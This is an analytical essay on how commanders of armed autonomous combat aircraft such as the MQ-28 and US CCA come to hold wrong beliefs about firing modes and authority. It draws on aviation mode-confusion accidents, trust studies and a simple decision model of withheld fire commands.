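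Naval aviators complete hundreds of hours of classes, simulators and flights before earning their wings, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Before each flight, the crew tests the aircraft, and a plane captain, who is responsible for its condition on the ground, signs off the checks. The pilot's confidence in the aircraft therefore depends partly on confidence in the people who check it. The article argues that the Navy should qualify autonomous software as narrowly as it qualifies pilots, who aren't allowed to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft just because they are qualified on the F/A-18. By the same reasoning, a commander who has learned the modes of the YFQ-42A shouldn't assume that the YFQ-44A has the same ones.

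Some of these checks change when nobody sits in the aircraft. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped load the missile for the Woomera shot, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that he was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit, but that his team adapted quickly. The bigger change may be for the commander, who could be taking off from another base and has to rely on someone else's checks. A commander who takes custody in flight also needs to know the aircraft's current setup, which may differ from what the checklist recorded on the ground.

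### Learning by flying together

Early experience of commanding CCA came from simulators. In the 2022 briefing, the US Air Force described F-22 and F-35 pilots and E-7 battle managers controlling simulated CCA, intercepting enemy aircraft and firing missiles. Simulation also dominated the MQ-28's development. Australia's air force chief said at the Australian Department of Defence press conference that, by September 2025, the programme had run more than 20,000 hours of tests on a digital twin, a computer model of the aircraft, and just over 150 hours in the air. These hours were for testing, not crew training, but they suggest how rare live experience is. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the US Air Force's CCA were due to join their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, only after September 2026.

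A simulator is well suited to teaching commanders what the aircraft will do without an order. An instructor can present a valid target, tell the trainee to give no order, and repeat this in every autonomy mode at no risk. Whether any service trains crews this way is not public.

Jbeily accepts that much of the training will have to happen in simulation, because a CCA may be dozens or hundreds of miles away and its commander may never see it. But he told TWZ that pilots also need "some element of live flight" before they will trust a CCA to use weapons. He compares this to the Navy's practice of having crews fire real missiles at target drones, since people under pressure fall back on their training. The U.S. Naval Institute article makes a similar case for repetition, predicting that unmanned refuelling of fighters, which made headlines the first time, will be routine by the hundredth.

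Both arguments are mainly about confidence. A hundred uneventful flights in formation would give a pilot good reason to believe that the aircraft won't collide with anything, but almost no information about whether it fires without an order. To learn that, the pilot would need to have seen how the aircraft behaves with a valid target in each mode, with and without an order to fire.

Wang and colleagues studied how trust in an autonomous system grew during real flights. The system could fly a small two-seat aeroplane from taxiing to landing, with a safety pilot aboard or a pilot supervising from the ground. It flew about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, displays and flight data, and rated from 0 to 1 how much they had trusted the system and how much trust each moment had required. The human took over when the trust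 required exceeded the actual trust.

Pilots needed little trust in the system during taxiing, more during take-off and the most at landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnects the system. A sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off raised the pilot's stress even when it was safe. Trust then grew slowly in cruise, where the system held its course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride. In tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, pilots accepted bigger movements when they were flying than when the system was, even though they knew the system had finer control.

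People also judged the same behaviour differently. The system taxied gently, as its designers intended, and the engineers were satisfied, but the test pilot sometimes got impatient and took over.

The study has serious limits as evidence. It had only five participants, who rated their trust from recordings, long after some of the flights. Most of the researchers work for Ribbit, the company that built the system. The aeroplane carried no weapons. These pilots learned through vibration, acceleration and a switch under one hand, which is probably still relevant to CCAs because a CCA's commander will feel none of its movements and will have to learn from a display.

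### Reading about the machine or practising with it

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment comparing formal instruction with direct experience. The 60 participants were university students and staff aged 18 to 39, a quarter of them women, and all had some experience of video games. Each participant flew one aircraft in a simple two-dimensional game while a computer program that followed fixed rules flew another. Together they had four minutes to identify targets as hostile or neutral. They could also identify the hostile targets' weapons, but only by flying within range of those weapons. The program's aircraft could survive more damage than the participant's.

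The program had three modes. In "auto" it chose where to search and whether to look for weapons. In "priorities" the participant made those choices and the program did the flying. In "override" the participant sent it to a point or told it to hold position.

The researchers divided the participants into groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about the program's route planning, decision rules, strengths and weaknesses, and practised without the program. Another played a practice round with it. The control group learned only what the program was for and how to command it, and also practised without it. Everyone then played four rounds.

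The researchers recorded scores, the time spent in each mode, and which aircraft identified what. They paused the game 12 times per person to ask where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken. Afterwards they measured workload and trust, interviewed all the participants, and gave them a three-question quiz on what the program would do in particular situations.

| Result | Control | Document | Practice round |
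|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Average quiz score out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Correct: one nearby target or a distant cluster? | 45% | 60% | 47.4% |
| Correct: will it detour to targets on its way? | 75% | 80% | 89.5% |
| Correct: will it favour an area with six more targets? | 30% | 45% | 47.4% |

The groups' game scores were similar, and the quiz differences were small enough to be chance. If all three quiz questions had two possible answers, as the published example did, guessing would have given an average score of 1.5, the same as the control group's. The other groups scored only slightly higher.

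The question about six more targets is the most relevant to weapons. In auto, the program favoured an area only if it had at least seven more targets than the next best, so six was not enough. More than half of every group got this wrong, including the people who had just read about the decision rules. Most participants said the formulas were too complex to use during play. Limits on an armed aircraft's range, area or time would be the same kind of rule, and a commander could easily remember that a limit exists but misjudge which side of it a target is on.

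Instruction changed how people used the program. Both taught groups were more likely than the control group to send it after weapons, which made sense because the program's aircraft was tougher, but the control group began to catch up in later rounds. The readers used override more than the others and auto less. People who had practised used auto more, especially in the first two rounds, and eight of them said it worked well, compared with two in the other groups. Six people who had not practised said they avoided auto because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment once the score counted.

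Each method had drawbacks. Eight readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read, and many of them settled into a safe strategy that left all the dangerous work to the program, which limited their scores to around 1,300. The practice group reported more effort and frustration, and its members were better at describing what the program did than explaining why.

Participants also brought prior beliefs with them. Some without a background in AI wrongly assumed that the program was learning as it went. In the two taught groups, people with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz, compared with 2.11 for people without it. The researchers suspect that the experienced participants applied what they knew of other systems to this one. The numbers are too small to be sure, but the result is what one would expect if people rely on analogies even after instruction.

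Individual habits also varied widely. Seven people sent the program so many detailed orders that they neglected their own aircraft, while others sent it none.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation. That seems sensible, but their game had no weapons to fire and no second person whose approval was needed, and the participants were not military pilots and played for only 16 minutes after training. The researchers also ran many statistical tests on small groups, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The finding most likely to apply to CCA is that people avoid a mode they have not tried, and that reading about it is not enough to make them comfortable using it.

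### What a reader would take from accounts of the MQ-28 shot

Published descriptions of the Woomera shot give very different impressions of who decided to fire. Boeing's release calls it an "autonomous weapon engagement" but also says the aircraft "received authorization" from the E-7A. Someone who saw only the first phrase might not conclude that the MQ-28 needed approval, as a reader of the whole release would.

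Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, Australia's air force chief, was the most explicit about authority. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), he said that the E-7A's custodian "provided the command authorities for the MQ-28 to deploy, engage and fire". A listener would infer that the aircraft would not have fired without the custodian's approval. It is unclear whether the custodian approved each step separately or all of them at once.

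Like Boeing's release, Air Data News' *Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat conducts first autonomous air-to-air missile shot* has a headline that suggests the aircraft acted alone, but its text places "engagement authority" with the E-7A operator throughout. The Aviationist's *Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) describes the MQ-28 as "controlled from aboard" the E-7A. A reader might picture the operator both steering the aircraft and launching the missile, as with a Predator.

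Other accounts suggest veto mode or no human decision at all. Army Recognition's *Australian Ghost Bat drone fires AIM-120 missile* says the aircraft "autonomously launched" its missile while someone in the E-7A "supervised" the engagement, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the aircraft would fire unless the supervisor intervened. Aviation News' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Marks Breakthrough With First Autonomous Air-to-Air Engagement* describes a "fully autonomous mission", praises "autonomous decision-making" and doesn't mention authorisation, so its readers could only conclude that the aircraft decided to fire.

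Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the MQ-28 "semi-autonomous", which would not tell a reader whether the aircraft needs approval for each shot.

People use the word "autonomous" loosely, which is part of the problem. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, make the same complaint about "military AI", which covers so many different systems that a claim about one may be false of another. They add that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of Palantir, a defence software company, without scrutiny. Something similar may have happened with the MQ-28, since Boeing used the word "autonomous" first and had an aircraft to sell. Governments can also have reasons to be vague. Conroy told the Sydney press conference that he wanted adversaries to be unsure whether a given Ghost Bat was sensing or fighting.

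There is no evidence that these accounts misled any pilot, and a crew that commands an MQ-28 will have much better information. The accounts are more likely to matter for people with no training on the aircraft, such as an allied officer planning a joint mission or a pilot about to start the course.

Official summaries can cause the same confusion. The U.S. Air Force's short notice about the first CCA missile shot refers to "the retention of human oversight for weapon release". That phrase fits veto mode as well as consent mode, because a person who can only stop a shot also has oversight. The Air Force's full press release about the same test rules out veto mode.

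## How does that picture come to differ from the aircraft's real behaviour?

A commander who has learned the modes correctly can still be wrong about what the aircraft will do, because its state can change during a flight without the commander knowing. Airline pilots had this problem when computers took over much of the flying.

Researchers first studied mode errors in word processors and other simple devices, where the same key does different things in different modes. These devices do nothing until the user presses something, so a mode error requires an action. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account didn't cover modern airliners, whose systems can change modes by themselves, for example on reaching a programmed altitude. A pilot can therefore also make a mode error by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods used the term mode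 awareness for the ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

One of their examples is the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, normally a harmless action. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier, where the same selection also switched on a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle and the programmed altitude limits had no effect. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within that range, and so had no reason to watch for a mode change.

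They also tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator, 14 with experience of the automation and six about to finish training on it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, but unusual situations exposed large gaps in their knowledge. When the researchers asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would otherwise push the power back up at that speed. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode. When the landing guidance signal failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the guidance had disappeared.

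In the mistake most relevant to fire decisions, some pilots entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would fly to it, and were surprised when nothing happened. Sarter and Woods compare this to giving a new target to a human crew member, who would take it as an instruction to go there. A commander would make the same mistake by marking a hostile track and expecting the unmanned aircraft to treat that as an order to fire.

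*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found that crews usually discover such errors from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding order, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. All three seem likely with an unmanned aircraft many miles from its commander. Relying on behaviour to reveal errors also works badly for weapons, because a missile launch reveals the error very late, and an aircraft silently waiting for an order does nothing for the commander to notice.

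### A throttle that stopped controlling speed

The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 is one of the best documented cases of mode confusion. The sequence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode, but the aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel, so it started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control speed. (This mode is unrelated to the hold mode of an armed aircraft.) None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that the throttle mode had changed.

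At 500 feet the speed had dropped to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but the engines were still at idle and the speed kept falling. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer do so. It struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

The pilot flying had missed the change to HOLD, but also had what the NTSB called a "faulty mental model" of the automation. Even a pilot who had seen the word HOLD could have made the same error if they thought the throttle would still protect the speed. HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine, reports that many of the Boeing 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not realise that the automatic throttle could become dormant. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Asiana argued that its crew had reasonably believed the throttle would keep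 the aircraft fast enough.

The NTSB mainly blamed how the crew managed the descent and monitored the speed, and it listed fatigue as a contributing factor, so mode confusion was only part of the cause. But it also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described the system inadequately, and it recommended better training on the throttle's modes.

The commander of an armed aircraft can also misunderstand a mode or miss a change of mode, which are separate mistakes. Or the commander may never have known the current mode, perhaps because someone else set it before handing over the aircraft. An investigator who knew only that the commander had waited for a shot could not tell which of these was the cause.

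### Believed mode against actual mode

The effect of a wrong belief depends on which mode the commander thinks the aircraft is in and which mode it is actually in. Suppose an unidentified track comes within range of an armed unmanned aircraft. The commander spends thirty seconds making sure it is not an airliner, concludes it is hostile, and wants it shot down. The track falls within the limits for veto mode, and there is no time to change modes.

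| Commander believes | So the commander | Aircraft is in hold | Aircraft is in consent | Aircraft is in veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Gives no order and looks for another aircraft to shoot | Does not fire: no shot, as expected | Waits for an order: missed shot | Fires during the check: unintended engagement |
| Consent | Says nothing during the check, then gives a fire command | Does not fire despite the command: missed shot | Fires on the command: correct shot | Fires during the check: unintended engagement |
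| Veto | Orders a stop during the check, then lifts it and waits | Does not fire: missed shot | Waits for an order: missed shot | Fires after the commander lifts the stop: correct shot |

Four of the six mistaken combinations end in a missed shot and two in an unintended engagement. The target is hostile in both unintended engagements, but only by chance, because the aircraft would also have fired at an airliner that fell within its limits. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is, because nobody has published figures on how often commanders of such aircraft mistake one mode for another.

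If policy allows only hold and consent, as the Air Force's rule for CCA appears to, the right-hand column disappears. The bottom row remains, because a commander can believe in a mode that the aircraft doesn't have. The belief that "it will fire by itself" is then always wrong. Whenever a shot is needed, the commander waits for an aircraft that is either waiting for consent or unable to fire. The shot may still happen if the target stays in range long enough for the commander to realise the mistake, or if someone else with the authority gives the order, but the belief puts every such shot at risk. Uneventful flights are unlikely to correct the belief.

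Unintended engagements can still happen under a rule against veto mode. A commander who thinks the aircraft is in hold might select "attack" only to make it follow a target, or to practise the procedure. If the aircraft is actually in consent mode, selecting "attack" commands it to fire.

A correct belief about one aircraft can also rest on a mistake that misleads the pilot about another weapon. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others often cite a US policy requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. A CCA pilot who believed in this requirement would still be right about how a CCA behaves, because of the Air Force's own rule. But the same pilot might expect consent mode from another weapon that fires unless stopped, which would put the pilot in the right-hand column of the table.

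### How a correct picture goes out of date

A commander can start a mission with an accurate picture and lose it without making any new mistake. Two of the ways this can happen contributed to trouble with an unarmed Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 while US border authorities were flying it.

The ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the same lever did different things on each. Its usual middle position on the camera console locked the camera's iris, but on whichever console was flying the aircraft, that position shut off the fuel. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot switched control to the other one without first matching the levers as the checklist required, and the engine stopped. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height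 but did not know why. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The engine of a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had stopped in much the same way in 2004, but its crew restarted it.

At Nogales, the same pilot stayed in charge and only the console changed. When custody passes between two people, there is also the problem that neither can see what the other knows. Sarter and Woods note that a system is harder to track when several people can change its settings without each other's agreement, especially if they have different habits. A fighter pilot taking over a CCA might expect it to be in consent mode because their squadron always sets it that way, when the ground crew had left it in hold. A setting on the new commander's display could also take effect at transfer, as the lever position did at Nogales.

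The Nogales investigation also found that pilots misunderstood what the Predator B would do if it lost its data link. The aircraft would fly a preset route, but pilots did not know where that route would begin. One pilot had entered a correct altitude for the route at the start of the mission, as required, but had not raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. The pilot didn't understand that the aircraft would therefore descend if the link failed.

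An armed aircraft may have similar instructions for its weapons. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from choosing and attacking new targets by themselves if communications failed. It did not bar them from attacking targets that an operator had already selected. An officer who remembered only "no new targets" might assume that a lost link stops every attack. The commander's display may also be out of date. The NTSB compared the frozen Predator console to a personal computer that hangs, where a user may not realise which functions have stopped. If a display keeps showing the last mode it received, the commander may see "consent" long after the aircraft has switched to another mode.

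When an authorisation expires, the aircraft's behaviour changes without anyone giving a new order. Sarter and Woods found that pilots had trouble remembering this kind of condition. The 737's automatic go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, is available only below 2,000 feet. Five of the 20 pilots remembered that figure, and eight more knew there was an altitude limit but not what it was. A commander who forgets how long an approval lasts may check on the aircraft after the approval has expired and take its silence to mean that it is still setting up the shot.

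Software updates can make long experience misleading. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Major Greg Search (2026), a US Air Force test pilot and the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A, warns that even an autonomous aircraft with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" would err if its latest update had a bug. He adds that the different CCA share a common autonomy core, so a single update could presumably change how several types behave. An update that works perfectly can also mislead pilots. If engineers cut how long an approval stays valid from sixty seconds to thirty, every pilot who had learned the old figure would be wrong until someone told them.

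A commander of several aircraft has to keep a separate picture of each. Four aircraft that can each be in hold or consent have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of modes, and adding veto raises that to 3⁴ = 81. Suppose a commander has a 95 percent chance of being right about any one aircraft, and errors are independent. The chance of being right about all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, so the commander is wrong about at least one aircraft nearly one time in five. Real errors would probably not be independent, since a commander who misunderstands consent mode will misjudge every aircraft in that mode.

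How many aircraft one person can manage depends heavily on the task. Search puts the number at one for someone landing a jet with a joystick and potentially hundreds for someone managing patrols in fixed areas. But a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have enough attention to send only one order every five minutes. In that time, links can fail, approvals can lapse and modes can change several times.

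### When unexpected behaviour is correct

In all these cases, unexpected behaviour is a useful warning that the commander's picture is wrong. This warning is less reliable when the aircraft's software has learned its behaviour from training data, because such software can find a workable solution that its commander would not have thought of. Search argues that commanders must learn to deal with behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected".

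Search's main evidence is the first live flight of a CCA under its autonomy core. The aircraft had to keep to a set altitude and speed and stay inside a defined area on the map, with the software working out which way to turn. A person or an ordinary autopilot following fixed rules could have done this easily. Search was there to take over if necessary, with an expert on the software on call. The aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn", and Search ordered it onto a preplanned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible collision.

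Intervening was sensible whether or not the software was at fault, because going to a known heading barely disrupted the test and a collision could have been disastrous. But Search does not explain why the aircraft turned as it did or whether it would have left the area. The turn might have been caused by a bug or a gap in the training data, or it might have been part of an odd route that would have worked. It is the only surprise from a live flight that Search describes, and Search judged it a bad one. The good surprises in the essay are hypothetical. The flight is therefore good evidence that learned software can surprise an expert during a very simple task, but little evidence of how often such surprises are useful.

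In one hypothetical example, a patrol area loses a corner. A human pilot would barely change the route, but the software might cut across the corner to cover more ground. The commander could first check whether the aircraft was still inside its permitted area. If it was outside, it would have either a fault or a wrong setting, however efficient its route. An aircraft inside the area could still be faulty, for example if it was flying in useless circles. The commander would therefore also need to know whether the new route still served the patrol's purpose, which is harder to judge from a moving symbol on a display.

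Search proposes probabilities as a better guide than intuition here. As an invented example, suppose a healthy aircraft makes a certain strange turn on 2 percent of patrols, an aircraft with a software fault makes it on 20 percent, and one patrol in 100 involves a fault. Out of 10,000 patrols, the 9,900 healthy ones produce 198 such turns and the 100 faulty ones produce 20. A commander who sees the turn should therefore put the chance of a fault at 20 in 218, or about 9 percent. If a hurried update raised the share of faulty patrols to one in ten, the chance would rise to 200 in 380, or about 53 percent. A commander who did not know about the update would still put it at about 9 percent, which would be far too low.

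Even a 9 percent chance of a fault would justify intervening when the aircraft is close to a crewed tanker. If it is alone, far ahead and in a good position to attack, the commander might reasonably let it continue. No fault probabilities are public for any CCA, and figures from a simulator could mislead because, as Search points out, sensor data in live missions may be worse than the data used in training. Search expects commanders who are under stress and have no guidance to reject whatever they do not understand, though this is one experienced pilot's prediction rather than an experimental result.

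Search argues for tolerating surprises mainly in how the aircraft flies. Search expects the software eventually to handle a whole mission, from engine start to return, except for selecting targets and using weapons. Under the Air Force's rule, a missile launch that no human ordered is always a fault, so the commander can recognise it as one without knowing any probabilities.

The reverse case is much harder to interpret. Suppose a commander gives a fire command and the aircraft turns away from the target. If it is moving to a better launch position, the commander should wait. If the command did not arrive, the commander should send it again. If the aircraft is in hold mode, the approval has expired, or the software has failed, neither waiting nor resending the command will help. The commander may have only a few seconds to identify the cause before the target is out of range.

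## When does a wrong belief keep a needed fire command from being given?

In the hypothetical case, the pilot sent an armed aircraft forward and never ordered it to fire. This was a withheld fire command, meaning one that the situation and the rules called for but that nobody gave in time. At least four different beliefs could have kept it from being given.

### Four reasons to say nothing

The pilot in that case believed "it will fire on its own". A pilot who wants the shot and believes this has no reason to ask a question or look for another shooter until the missile is overdue.

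A commander can also know that the aircraft is waiting for an order but wrongly believe they are not allowed to give it. A fighter pilot who had learned the job as the crews did it at Woomera might wait for the command aircraft even on a day when the pilot held fire authority.

People who carry weapons are often unsure when they may use them. The U.S. Naval Institute (2005) reported that an interviewer asked five soldiers guarding the occupation headquarters in Baghdad when they could use deadly force, and got five different answers. All five also feared getting in trouble for firing in defence of themselves or others, even if the shot was lawful. This is a tiny sample, but the answers suggest two separate problems. A soldier may not know the rule, or may know it and doubt that superiors will support anyone who uses it.

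Mixed formations also raise the question of whose rules apply. Phillips (1993), in *Rules of Engagement*, describes Canadian fighter pilots who protected coalition ships in the Persian Gulf in the early 1990s. Their government set their mission, while American commanders directed their patrols through daily orders and through controllers in radar aircraft or on ships. According to Phillips, the pilots' first concern was to understand when they could fire to protect themselves or others without starting the war. A CCA's commander could similarly be assigned a mission by one person while another controls the fight.

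Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units. But a pilot might still wonder whether that covers firing a missile to save an uncrewed jet forty miles away.

A commander may withhold a needed fire command because they believe it will not work. They may think that the aircraft is in hold mode, that the data link has dropped, or that the software will reject the command. In some designs, the software can do so. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, used a simulator study to estimate how often unmanned aircraft rejected a pilot's command and how often pilots repeated one. A pilot might not give another command after the last three have failed.

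Finally, the commander may think the unmanned aircraft's target report is probably wrong. In this case, the commander understands the mode, has the authority and expects the order to work, but suspects that the track reported as hostile is an airliner or a friendly jet. Researchers have studied this kind of doubt in experiments on trust.

Any of these beliefs can be true, and then withholding the fire command isn't a mistake about the system. Colonel Hays Parks, a lawyer who helped write American rules of engagement, describes such a case in a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article. Before the 1986 air strike on Libya, an Air Force headquarters told F-111 crews not to bomb unless all their targeting systems worked, although they could have bombed accurately without the backups. Several crews therefore didn't bomb. One flew to Tripoli, found the target and passed over it while still trying to get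 a backup system working. The crews correctly believed that they weren't allowed to release their bombs. If the decision was a mistake, it was the headquarters' mistake, and better training for the crews wouldn't have changed it.

### What a fire command is worth

A simple decision rule helps show how each belief keeps a commander from giving the fire command. The rule is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study.

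Let q be the chance, as the commander sees it, that the aircraft will fire without an order. If it won't, let a be the believed chance that a command takes effect. The command then changes what happens with probability a(1 − q), because it makes no difference if the aircraft was going to fire anyway or if the order fails. Let p be the chance that the target is hostile, L the loss if a hostile target is left alone, and F the loss from a wrongful shot. A shot that the command causes avoids L with probability p and incurs F with probability 1 − p. Giving the command also has a cost, c, such as the attention it takes. The command is worth giving when

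a(1 − q)[pL − (1 − p)F] > c

This assumes that every missile hits and that a duplicate command does no harm. If the aircraft might treat a duplicate command as a request for a second missile, a commander who expected it to fire on its own would have another reason not to give the command.

This example uses L = 100, F = 200 and c = 10. These values make a wrongful shot twice as bad as a missed one, a ratio that may be too low when the shot could start a war. The table starts with a commander whose beliefs are accurate, then changes one belief at a time.

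| What the commander believes | Changed value | Left side of the rule | Cost of the command | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate picture | None: p = 0.9, a = 0.95, q = 0 | 66.5 | 10 | Command |
| "It will fire on its own" | q = 0.9 | 6.65 | 10 | Silence |
| "The order will not work" | a = 0.1 | 7 | 10 | Silence |
| "Its target report is probably wrong" | p = 0.6 | −19 | 10 | Silence |
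| "I am not allowed to order this" | c = 70 | 66.5 | 70 | Silence |

The last row depends on how certain the commander is that they lack authority. A commander who is certain will probably not consider the shot at all, while one who is unsure may count the risk of punishment against giving the order. If they see an even chance that the order is forbidden, and the penalty for being caught giving a forbidden order is 120, the expected penalty is 60. Added to the original 10, that makes 70, slightly more than the command is worth.

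Where the values above are small but positive, a commander who thinks that the aircraft will probably fire by itself, or that the order will probably fail, would still give the command if giving it had no drawback of its own. The value for a doubtful target is negative because the commander expects the shot itself to do more harm than good. With a 0.6 chance that the target is hostile, the expected benefit of firing, pL, is 60 and the expected harm, (1 − p)F, is 80.

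How wrong a commander must be to withhold a needed fire command also depends on which belief is wrong. If their other beliefs are accurate, the commander has to be about 85 percent sure that the aircraft will fire without the command, or believe that the command has less than about a one in seven chance of working. But their estimate of the chance that the target is hostile only has to fall from 90 to 70 percent. These thresholds depend on the chosen costs, and a higher F would make doubt about the target matter even more.

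Several smaller doubts can also combine to keep a command from being given. Suppose the commander thinks there is an even chance that the aircraft will fire by itself, an even chance that a command would work if it doesn't, and an 80 percent chance that the target is hostile. Any one of these beliefs alone would leave the command worth more than 30. Together they reduce its value to 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10, which is too little to justify giving it. An investigator therefore wouldn't find a single false belief that explains why the commander didn't give the command.

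Pilots don't do this arithmetic in combat, and nobody has measured these values for a CCA. The rule is still useful because it distinguishes a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information. Telling the commanders in the table to be bolder wouldn't correct what they believe.

### Why each silence needs a different cure

A pilot who expects the aircraft to fire by itself needs to learn that it is waiting for an order, ideally from a message that arrives while the target is still in range. Reminding this pilot that they have fire authority might not help, because they may already know that and think no order is needed.

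A pilot who believes someone else must approve the shot needs a clear statement of who holds fire authority, especially after a change of custody. Pilots who know the rule but fear punishment, as the soldiers in Baghdad did, need assurance that superiors such as their squadron commander will back them, which a mode display cannot provide.

If the pilot doubts that an order will work but the link is sound, an acknowledgement from the aircraft and some practice could correct the belief. If the link does fail nine times in ten, engineers need to fix it, and persuading the pilot to trust it would only make them waste time using it.

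A pilot who is unsure about the target needs better evidence. Urging this pilot to fire more readily could be dangerous, because the same doubt will sometimes stop a pilot from shooting down an airliner.

General efforts to build trust could also backfire if they raise a pilot's confidence in the aircraft's abilities but also lead the pilot to expect it to fire without an order. Suppose a pilot knows that the aircraft won't fire without an order but thinks an order has only a 50 percent chance of working. With p = 0.9, the command is worth 35, and the pilot gives it. After many impressive demonstrations, the pilot thinks an order is 95 percent likely to work, but also wrongly believes the aircraft is 90 percent likely to fire without one. The command's value falls to 6.65, and the pilot doesn't give it.

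### Too busy to give the order

A commander who understands the situation correctly can still fail to give a needed fire command because they are flying their own aircraft, avoiding a missile or listening to the radio. Such distraction is a serious alternative explanation to all four wrong beliefs, because the data link would carry no fire command in either case.

The most relevant numbers come from early modelling at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school. In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) built a computer model of one pilot who flies a fighter and commands three unmanned aircraft against four enemies. They based it on video of nine experienced former military pilots in a simulator. Each pilot had ten minutes to destroy the enemies before a friendly bomber arrived and became vulnerable. Commands ranged from "turn left" to "attack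 target".

The model scores each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement, and adds the scores of tasks that overlap. The researchers treated a total of 60 as the point where a pilot has too much work to do it all well. Averaged over time in 30 runs, the total was 42.34 with the unmanned aircraft and 33.83 without them. In a typical run with them, the total briefly passed 60 twice, both times when a radio message arrived during other work, and peaked at about 61. In a run without them, it never exceeded 47.

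In the model, sending a command has a demand score of 6.6 to 7.3, about the same as receiving a radio message, while deciding whether to override an unmanned aircraft scores 11.2. If these scores are roughly right, a busy pilot is more likely to miss a chance to fire because they had no time to assess the situation than because giving the order took too much effort. Radio messages add to overload, which is a problem because a pilot who isn't sure who has fire authority would probably have to ask by radio.

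The model pilot did much better with the unmanned aircraft, though this compares four aircraft with one. Over 1,000 runs, an average of 1.58 of the four enemies survived, compared with 3.78 when the pilot fought alone. With the unmanned aircraft, the pilot destroyed all four in 18.4 percent of runs. Andrews and colleagues don't report how many of the surviving enemies escaped because the pilot never ordered an attack, so we can't tell from their results how often workload keeps a pilot from ordering one.

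The study probably underestimates the workload of real combat. The researchers left out some instrument checks and the physical strain of hard manoeuvres, and they expected real missions to involve more radio traffic. They also assumed that all pilots were equally skilled and that each sent the unmanned aircraft ahead before joining the fight. Andrews concluded in the related thesis that one pilot could command up to three unmanned aircraft with an acceptable workload, given the right mix of simple and complex commands. This result comes from one scenario and a model that the researchers checked against the same simulator study they used to build it.

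In principle, reducing a pilot's workload can show whether missing fire commands result from overwork or a false belief. If a second crew member takes over the radio and the pilot starts giving the commands, the pilot was probably too busy before. A pilot who thinks the aircraft will fire by itself would stay silent even with nothing else to do.

Workload and a wrong belief are likely to combine, because busy people drop tasks that they think will take care of themselves. Suppose a commander with otherwise accurate beliefs is 60 percent sure that the aircraft will fire on its own. The command is then worth 66.5 × 0.4 = 26.6 to them. They give it when they have time to spare and the burden of giving it is 10, but not when a radio call and a warning light raise that burden to 30. The commander would be right to blame workload, but if they had known that the aircraft would not fire on its own,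 the command would have been worth 66.5 and they would have given it despite the extra work.

No published experiment seems to measure how often people withhold fire commands because of a mistaken belief about authority. Researchers could run one in a simulator. They would give every participant the same targets, workload and real authority, but brief half of them clearly and half ambiguously about who gives the order. Whenever a participant let a target go, the researchers would ask who the participant had thought had authority to fire, and only then reveal whether the target was hostile. Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from investigations of real attacks in which people had weapons available and didn't use them.

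### The attack on the USS Stark

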